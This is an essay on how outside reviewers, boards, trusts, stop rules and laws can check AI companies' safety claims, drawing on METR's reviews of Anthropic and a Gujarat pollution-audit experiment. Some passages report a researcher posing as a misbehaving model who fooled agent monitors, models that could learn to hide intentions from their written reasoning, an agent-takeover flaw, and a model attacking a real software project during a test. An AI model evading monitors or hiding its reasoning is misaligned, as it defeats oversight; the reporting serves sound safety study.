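### What a second opinion is worth

The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a new model is below a capability threshold. If it is below, the lab will say so 95% of the time. If it is not, the lab will still say "below" 60% of the time, because its tests are weak or its staff are optimistic. Once the lab has said "below", the chance that it is right is:

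0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 79%

The lab's "below" verdict raises the probability that a model is below the threshold by only nine points, because the lab would often have said the same about a dangerous model. If external review cuts the share of dangerous models wrongly judged "below" from 60% to 20%, that probability rises to about 92%. Out of 1,000 such models, the lab alone would clear 180 that had crossed the threshold, and external review would reduce that number to 60.

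The gain shrinks if reviewers have to rely on the lab's own evidence. Suppose half of the 180 mistakes come from faulty test data that the reviewers cannot check. If they catch two thirds of the other 90, 120 mistakes remain and the figure is only 85%. Reviewers who read only the lab's summary might catch none.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on how to get honest reviews comes from a two-year experiment with factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants there that could pollute heavily had to submit an audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

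Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and risked losing their certificate if they filed false reports. Despite these rules, some auditors probably took no readings at all. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees.

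The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system:

- They chose each plant's auditor at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the readings were.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

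Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but when engineers repeated the measurements, 59% of the readings were above it. Auditors reported 73% of readings just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant had complied.

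The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from better auditors.

The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. A few very high readings at plants under the old system also inflated the average reduction. Capping the most extreme values lowered it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

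Every plant in the new system got all the changes together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, but two results offer clues. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to earn more for accuracy. Auditors who had recently had a reading re-checked also became more accurate, even at plants under the old system, where they had not expected any checks.

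Someone reviewing an AI lab could copy the Gujarat re-checks by rerunning the lab's capability tests, but could not re-measure the chance of a catastrophe the way an engineer can re-measure the same chimney ten days later. The auditors there also knew, or could easily have found out, that their readings were wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to stop deliberate misreporting than about how to correct a company that sincerely believes its model is safe.

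### How METR's access to Anthropic has grown

METR's reviews share some features with Gujarat's old audit rules and some with its new ones. Anthropic decides whether to give METR access, much as a plant chose its auditor under the old rules. But according to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment for its November 2026 assessment, only free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure the use of their models. The table compares three of METR's reviews.

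| Published | What METR saw | Time | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, on sabotage risk | Full report, internal review, written answers, one staff interview | 10 weeks | Could check for secrets before publication; changed nothing |
| March 2026, on sabotage risk | Full report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | 3 weeks | Could require redactions or veto publication; METR reworded one minor point |
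| November 2026, on the pace of research | Internal data on tests, computing power, staffing and AI use; about 15 interviews | 11 weeks | Could require redactions, which METR could disclose; withheld most of the key evidence |

For the 2025 review, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's analysis depended on. These included that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability, and that METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen. METR asked Anthropic to let employees read its answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but had done only one interview by the time it published.

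METR's questions uncovered a mistake. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure is dangerous because a model that is penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not check everything this way. For example, it had to take Anthropic's estimates of the growth in effective resources between models largely on trust.

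One interview is also a weak check. If one employee in ten knew that an answer was wrong, a randomly chosen interviewee would have a 10% chance of knowing. With 15 randomly chosen interviewees, the chance that at least one knew would be 79%, though employees who volunteer to talk are not a random sample.

The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), also drew on private correspondence. Anthropic told METR that its experiments with one test of covert sabotage had flaws, and that Claude Opus 4.6 was probably worse at the task than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to suspect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic later revised its report, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones.

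During that review, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. It did not use the veto, but a reader of a favourable review could not have known whether an unfavourable one would have appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to let companies remove secrets but not block a review.

By October 2026, Anthropic had begun to give a METR team access like that of its employees, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members use company computers and desks and have nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. It also reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal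 AI Tools* (2026) notes.

Anthropic says it wants to account publicly for its decisions but cannot publish everything behind them, because some of the information would help criminals or competitors. It is working with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, cautioned that reviewers need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

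Working inside a company can also make it harder to stay detached. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find impartiality psychologically impossible. The Gujarat results are more encouraging, since the same auditors became much more truthful once their incentives changed. But those auditors visited a plant for about a day at a time, while an embedded reviewer may share an office for months with the people she is assessing.

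### When the public sees only the verdict

METR's closest review of Anthropic is the hardest for outsiders to check. In its November assessment, METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the material was confidential and could help other AI developers move faster.

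That concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research could help its rivals do the same and accelerate the race that Amodei wants to slow. Anthropic would also lose a commercial advantage by publishing it, so the company would have had a motive to withhold the evidence even if it did not care about the race.

METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its own conclusions depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation of it as well as METR's honesty.

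According to Mowshowitz, the report led many people to expect faster AI progress, but Brinsa complained that "the public got the verdict without the evidence". If Anthropic gave the same hidden evidence to another team, and that team reached its conclusion without seeing METR's, readers could at least compare the two conclusions. Plosser and Santos used the same idea when they compared several banks' estimates for the same loan.

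The number of redactions is a poor guide to how much the public is missing, because a company can avoid redactions by leaving evidence out of its report from the start. METR considered the redactions in the 2025 report small and justified. In the March 2026 review, it thought that publishing any of the five redacted passages in full would do Anthropic some harm without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk. Two months later, METR had no specific redactions to comment on in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). But the section under review relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised, and METR did not assess whether the company should have published more.

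Sharing secrets with reviewers also creates a security risk. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) reports that attackers stole a key to METR's account for public AI models in March and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had left exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Requiring reviewers to work on the company's computers reduces this risk, but it also gives the company more control over what they can see and take away.

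### Four companies at once

For the joint pilot assessment in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR reported that, apart from the exceptions it marked, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

A joint exercise makes it harder for one company to insist on special terms, because readers can see what the others accepted. The reviewer can also notice when one company's answers are unusually vague. But all four companies took part voluntarily, so the exercise revealed nothing about those that stayed out, such as xAI.

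METR also sent one of its researchers to spend several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors AI agents for severe misbehaviour. METR's June progress report (2026) says that the researcher, posing as a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have raised an alarm almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same. A reviewer who had only read a description of the monitors might have missed both the weakness and the reason it was not yet serious.

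### Government testers

The British and American governments have their own testers. Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In late 2024, the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them.

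They have also found specific faults. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that uses a computer on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

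Government testers do not need a lab's money, and they can draw on secret knowledge of weapons that a nonprofit lacks. But they have mostly tested particular abilities and safeguards, and finding a flaw in a filter is a different task from judging whether a company's overall risk is low. Governments also have their own interests, since they buy AI systems and want their countries' companies to succeed. Outside testers can also make the same mistakes as labs. Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during one of the British institute's tests.

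The reviewers are not fully independent of one another either. METR is a partner of the British institute and belongs to a consortium that the American standards agency set up. If the reviewers use the same methods, they may miss the same problems, and two favourable reviews would then be weaker evidence than they seem.

### Four levels of assurance

Outsiders need some way to tell a thorough review from a superficial one. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

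- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly speak about one particular system. The paper recommends this as the minimum for all developers of frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company. It is the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers.
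- **AAL-3** would require auditors to take still less for granted, but it is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4**, also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company.

METR's 2025 review resembles AAL-1 because it depended on Anthropic's answers, few of which METR could verify. Its November 2026 assessment had some features of AAL-2, but it examined the pace of research, not the whole company.

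The levels mostly describe how far auditors can trust the facts they receive. A company that honestly shares every fact but draws an overly optimistic conclusion would pass a test for deception. Auditors have to challenge the reasoning to catch that error, which sometimes requires no special access. The six people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case found its main weaknesses from published documents. More access would have helped them judge how much those weaknesses mattered.

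Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own tests instead of only checking the company's, and to state the conditions under which a finding stops being valid. For example, a finding could lapse automatically if the company changes its model. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence the conclusion. Its board and executives would get the full audit, even if the public got a redacted version.

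Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait for some time before moving between an auditing job and an AI company. The paper also proposes a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, similar to the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Companies, governments or philanthropists would have to pay for these proposals. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, so they have an interest in seeing the field grow, though that does not make the proposals wrong.

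Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the science is not yet mature enough to support talk of "auditing". A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with its invoices and with established rules. But there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, so two competent auditors could see the same evidence and disagree. A formal label such as AAL-2 might then suggest more certainty than anyone has.

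### Whether METR can afford to disagree

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026), the writer Gyges objects that METR has social and financial ties to the industry, that its staff is small, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access.

The financial tie is weaker than in Gujarat, where the plants paid their auditors. METR is not paid for its reviews, and Anthropic states that its evaluators should not own shares in the company. But METR depends on labs for access and tokens, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A lab that ended the relationship could therefore damage work unrelated to the review.

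Social ties are harder to regulate. AI safety is a small field, and reviewers and lab staff may be friends or past or future colleagues. A reviewer may hesitate to embarrass people she likes, or may trust a claim because she respects the person who made it. Waiting periods between jobs would make reviewers less likely to go easy on a lab in the hope of being hired there, but wouldn't remove the influence of friendship.

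METR's size limits how much it can check. About two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the November assessment, or roughly 27 weeks of one person's work. If four companies each published four risk reports a year, reviewing just one topic per report that closely would take about nine full-time staff, and each report covers several topics. Hiring more reviewers would help, but the labs often want to hire the people best able to do this work too.

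Because a lab can revoke a reviewer's access, she has the same incentive the Gujarat auditors had to be lenient enough that the client invites her back. The lab does not need to threaten her, since she knows that the next invitation is voluntary. But a lab that shut out a reviewer after a critical report would draw attention to the criticism.

Anthropic's conduct so far does not suggest retaliation. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its original verdict on Anthropic's case that automated research posed very little risk: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." By August, METR had begun a larger assessment inside the company, and in October Anthropic announced closer access. In November, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic again, this time over whether the company's models had already crossed a warning threshold.

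Even so, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about catastrophic risk in each of these reviews. A company can more easily tolerate a reviewer who criticises its reasoning than one who calls its model too dangerous to use. Nobody can know how either organisation would behave in that situation until METR reaches a conclusion that would make Anthropic lose a major product.

### Reviewers who lean towards alarm

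Reviewers can also be biased toward pessimism. Few people who think AI is harmless choose a career looking for its dangers, so self-selection could make reviewers pessimistic, just as it makes founders optimistic. Like intelligence analysts, reviewers may expect more blame for a missed danger than for a false alarm.

In the earlier example, the lab and its reviewers together cleared 95% of the models that were below the threshold and 20% of those that were not. If more cautious reviewers cleared 80% and 10% instead, a "below" verdict would be right 95% of the time rather than 92%. Out of 1,000 models, the number of dangerous ones cleared would fall from 60 to 30, but the number of false alarms would rise from 35 to 140. The stricter review would be worthwhile only if wrongly clearing a dangerous model were at least 3.5 times as bad as wrongly holding back a safe one, which is probably true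 for a possible catastrophe but may not be for a minor risk.

METR's record does not show a consistent lean towards alarm. It has repeatedly accepted Anthropic's low ratings, and it dropped objections when Anthropic supplied better evidence. Its 2025 trial found that AI tools slowed programmers down, a result that does not support the view that AI is dangerously powerful. METR's staff also failed to foresee how much AI would speed up Anthropic's research in 2026.

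Safety cases with planted flaws could test reviewers for both kinds of bias, as well as testing premortems and AI critics. A lab could instead appoint one team to argue that a model is too dangerous, another to argue that it is safe enough, and a third to decide between them. This second method costs more, but it does not require a completely unbiased reviewer.

### Reviews that come too late

Most of METR's published reviews of Anthropic came after the company had released the model or report under review. METR began its 2025 review about three months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. When it finished its first review of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, the public had been using the model for weeks. METR published its verdicts on the research sections of the February and August 2026 risk reports about three months after each report.

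Reviewers who assess a model after its release can see how it behaved in use. METR relied partly on such evidence when it agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Late reviews can also improve the next report or lead the company to strengthen its safeguards. But if reviewers caught 120 wrong verdicts among the 1,000 models only after release, all 120 dangerous models would already be in use.

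External reviewers can assess a model before release, as METR did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But tests take time, and a lab may finish a model only days before it wants to launch. Reviewers who work inside the company throughout training can prepare most of their assessment in advance, but the company would still have to agree to delay the launch if they asked for another week.

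## Who can overrule a company's leaders

A reviewer who finds a danger can ask a lab to delay its launch, but the chief executive can refuse. The finding then affects the launch only if someone else is able and willing to stop it.

### What stronger boards changed

A board can restrain an overconfident chief executive without changing her mind. The best evidence comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The act and new stock exchange rules required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and a fully independent audit committee. *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda, 2015) used this change as a natural experiment.

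They measured a chief executive's confidence by the value of the stock options she could have cashed in but had kept. Across about 22,000 company-years from 1992 to 2012, they then estimated how confidence affected investment. In simplified form:

investment = b × confidence + c × confidence × after + other factors

Here "after" is 1 from 2002 onwards and 0 before. The number b is the extra investment associated with confidence before the act, and c is how much that changed afterwards. *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* (2014), a draft of the study, estimated b at 1.88 and c at −1.40, so the extra investment fell by about three quarters. It fell by 63% when the researchers compared each company only with itself. After the act, confident chief executives also took fewer risks and paid higher dividends, and their companies' market values improved. Measured confidence stayed fairly stable, which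 suggests that the act constrained these executives more than it changed their beliefs.

The dot-com crash came shortly before the act and might have made the boldest executives more cautious even without it. Banerjee and colleagues therefore looked at companies that had already met the new requirements for several years. Confident chief executives at those companies mostly showed no significant change. This check is limited because only about 7,500 company-years had the necessary board data, and a small sample can miss a real change. Some of the improvement in profits may also have come from accounting that made them look better than they were.

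In *Can strong boards and trading experience help CEOs make better decisions?*, Kolasinski and Li (2011) studied takeovers. They classed a chief executive as overconfident if she was about to buy her own company's shares and lose money on them compared with shares in companies of similar size. They defined a strong board as one with four to twelve members and an independent majority. The odds of a takeover were 1.5 times as high under an overconfident chief executive without a strong board, and 1.11 times as high with one. For takeovers in an unrelated industry, which tend to be worse deals, the factors were 2.24 and 1.49.

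The strong boards did not hold back chief executives whose share purchases made money, so they seem to have distinguished justified confidence from overconfidence. They reduced the number of takeovers by overconfident chief executives, but the deals that went through were no better. An independent majority made a significant difference only when the board was small enough, and the main result for all takeovers narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

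Directors who doubt a takeover can look up the price of similar companies, but if they doubt a safety claim, they depend mostly on evidence from the company's own staff. An overconfident leader may not have gathered much of that evidence. *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance* (Goel and Thakor, 2008) presents a model in which overconfident chief executives spend too little on producing information.

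### OpenAI's board and its safety committee

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he had his job back four days after his dismissal. Most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

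The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but they could not run a company without its staff. Many employees also had money at stake, since a planned share sale depended on OpenAI staying intact. The board gave very little explanation, which made its decision easy to attack. An independent review found that the directors had acted over a breakdown in trust, not over safety, so nobody knows whether employees would have sided with Altman against a board that had shown them evidence of a dangerous model.

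OpenAI has since given a committee a narrower power that might be easier to use. When the company restructured in October 2025, it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general. Under the memorandum, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The foundation can also appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, although it owns only 26% of the shares.

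However, Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides on releases, so the committee has to step in to stop one. If it is unsure and does nothing, the release goes ahead. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which should make it easier for him to say no.

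The appointment of Paul Christiano should too. He is an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board and the committee in September 2026, and he can observe the commercial board but not vote on it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, so he does not seem to have chosen the company because he shared its founder's optimism.

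A committee like this also needs staff who will bring it bad news. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public shows that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single "Class F" share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything that shareholders decide, including the election of the other three directors.

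*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how the share works. New stock cannot dilute it. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. It disappears if the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Each founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep their say, and all seven have pledged to give away 80%. Giving away shares would weaken a founder's financial reason to launch a risky model, but it would not reduce honest overconfidence.

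The trust's majority on the board should allow it to overrule the founders, but only indirectly. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer rule on the safety evidence. If the trustees disagreed with a ruling, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they had chosen, and the directors would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that decisions about releasing a dangerous model go to the board.

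The trust can also lose its majority by failing to fill a vacant seat. One of the trust's four directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break ties. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, pointed this out and urged the trust to fill the seat.

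*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks well suited to governing a company but not to overseeing AI safety. Its four trustees in October were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They can probably recognise an evasive answer, but they would need their own advisers to judge whether a model could hide its abilities, and Anthropic employs many of the people who could advise them.

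Meta and xAI have no comparable trust. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes at Meta with about 13% of the shares, so he could replace any director who opposed him. xAI became part of SpaceX in 2026, and Elon Musk controls most of SpaceX's votes. Demis Hassabis, by contrast, answers to the management of Alphabet, Google's parent company. But two of Google's founders together hold a slim majority of Alphabet's votes.

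Investors have done well out of founder control. Lichtenberg cites a finding by the finance professor Jay Ritter that since 1980, technology companies with more than one class of share have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But share prices reflect harm to people outside the company only if the company has to pay for it.

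### Rules that bind a later self

A founder can also restrain herself by promising in advance to stop under certain conditions. This makes sense if she expects to become more optimistic when a launch is near and customers are waiting.

Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would do 20 times as much harm as delaying a safe one. Releasing a model is then worthwhile only if the chance that it is dangerous is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. A founder promises not to release any model that fails a certain test. On launch day a model fails, but she has found reasons to doubt the test and now puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 2%, so she would release it if she had not made the promise.

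Whether the stop rule helps depends on her calibration. If 2% of the models she rates this way are dangerous, then over 100 such launches the rule prevents two disasters, which would have caused 40 units of harm, but causes 98 needless delays, which add up to 98 units. She would be better off without it. If 10% are dangerous, the rule prevents 200 units of harm and causes 90. A stop rule therefore helps overconfident people most, and they are also the most likely to think on launch day that it no longer makes sense.

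A voluntary policy is a weak version of such a rule, because the company can rewrite it. Anthropic did so in February 2026 with the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the promise to pause. Nathan Calvin, whose list of complaints Mowshowitz reproduces, objects that the company abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was under control. He adds that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, and that this framework has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Anthropic announced only nine months after the change that it had met its threshold for automated research, which also supports the critics.

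Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. He argues more broadly that a company has far more influence on its rivals when it is at the frontier, and that it would give up that influence by pausing alone. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic takes the same position in its filing to investors: it will admit outside evaluators, but it will slow down only if the whole industry does.

This defence has some merit, since Anthropic wrote the first version of the policy in 2023, when it could still hope that other companies would adopt equally strict rules. But if a company can relax its rule whenever rivals are racing, the rule fails under the same conditions that make founders hurry. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar exception, which allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A compromise would be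 to let a company loosen its rule only after a delay, such as six months, or only with the trust's consent, so that it could adapt to new circumstances but not drop a requirement because of pressure to launch.

### Employees who object

Employees often see a problem before directors or regulators do. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report a crime or a breach of the rules, but a company can build a dangerous model without breaking any rule. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, partly fills that gap. It forbids developers to retaliate against employees who reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

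The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a problem by chance may not be covered. It applies to reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to reports to journalists or outside evaluators. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter, which gives the board one source of bad news that does not pass through the chief executive.

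*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) is an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies from three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026. They wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside safety organisations. One of them had been METR's technical contact in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They denied being the source of a leak to the press. The letter gives only their side of a disputed dismissal. Even if OpenAI had good reasons, colleagues who do not know what is allowed will probably be overly cautious, and reviewers like METR will learn less.

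### What the laws require

Three sets of rules apply, or soon will, to the largest developers' safety claims. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act largely follows SB 53. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with the binding AI Act.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
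| Disclosure | Public safety framework, a public report with each new model, and regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | Much as in California | Safety framework and model report to the EU's AI Office; public summaries where needed |
| Outside assessment | Not compulsory, but the company must disclose how far outsiders took part | Not compulsory | Compulsory under the code for the riskiest models, with exceptions |
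| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Power to block a model | None | None | The European Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and the legislature then agreed to drop the ban.

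SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company clearly breaks the law if it deliberately understates a risk, but if it does so out of sincere overconfidence, it breaks the law only if a court finds that confidence unreasonable, which would be hard to show when experts disagree about the risk.

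The law also requires each large developer to follow its own published framework, which makes previously voluntary promises enforceable. That gives companies a reason to promise less, and may explain why a company would keep a modest compliance document alongside a more ambitious policy. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, while the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. At that rate, it earns $1 million in about eight minutes, and its maximum EU fine would be about $2 billion. But even in the EU, a company does not need permission before releasing a model. The Commission has to find a serious risk and act on it, and by then people may have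 been using the model for months.

### The federal bills of late 2026

No federal law lets the US government block a model on safety grounds, but three proposals before Congress would allow it. As of 4 December 2026, none had become law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in the newsletter Transformer. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

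The three proposals are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not begin for 18 months.

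The burden of proof matters most in such bills. Suppose that a regulator puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 10%. The company could not release the model if it had to show that the chance was below 1%, but it could if the government had to show that danger was more likely than not. Since evidence about catastrophic risk is nearly always inconclusive, the burden of proof will often determine whether a model is released. Calvin's complaint about the draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress was largely that it set the bar for government intervention far too high.

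### Making optimism expensive

Liability doesn't require anyone to forbid a launch. If a company must pay for the damage its models do, an overconfident leader eventually pays for her mistakes. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues found, in *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions*, that shareholders sue overconfident executives more often than others, and that these executives behaved more cautiously after a lawsuit. Kolasinski and Li likewise found that overconfident chief executives made fewer takeovers after losing money on their own companies' shares. Personal losses may curb overconfidence even though years of feedback on stock market forecasts did not.

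That lesson comes too late to prevent a catastrophe. A company also cannot pay more than it owns. If it is worth $500 billion and causes $5 trillion of damage, the victims recover at most a tenth of their losses. No statute can remove that limit, including the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.

Compulsory insurance would put a price on the risk before any damage occurs. Suppose a lab estimates a 0.1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage in a year, and an insurer estimates a 1% chance. The lab would consider $10 million a fair premium, but the insurer would ask for at least $100 million. A confident lab would refuse to buy at that price, so the insurance would have to be compulsory. Like the lab, the insurer has no record of AI catastrophes to work from, but it loses money if its estimate is too low.

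### The price of a veto

Restraining leaders has drawbacks even when it works. Goel and Thakor's model predicted that Sarbanes-Oxley would reduce investment as well as improve the information investors receive. Moderate overconfidence can also help a leader. *When Overconfident CEOs Deliver Higher Returns* found that overconfident chief executives earned more from takeovers during merger waves because they moved earlier than others. A lab that waits for a committee may lose customers to one that does not, and patients or programmers may wait longer for a useful system.

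Giving more people a veto quickly increases the share of safe models that are wrongly blocked. Suppose that a board, a safety committee and a regulator each wrongly block 10% of safe models and wrongly pass 30% of dangerous ones. If they judge independently and any of them can stop a release, only 2.7% of dangerous models get through, but 27% of safe ones are blocked. If all three rely on the same company report, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and if their errors coincide completely, three vetoes work no better than one.

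Regulators usually depend on the companies they regulate, as the US aviation regulator depended on Boeing when it certified the 737 MAX. An AI regulator would start with less experience than the labs and pay lower salaries. It might have to use the labs' tests and vocabulary, and eventually hire their former staff. Officials could also be too alarmed, as outside reviewers can be, and block too much.

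Large companies can also benefit from regulation by asking for rules that they already meet and smaller rivals do not. Anthropic's record is mixed. Amodei says that when AI regulation was unpopular, the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed. But its leaked federal bill would have overridden significant parts of state law.

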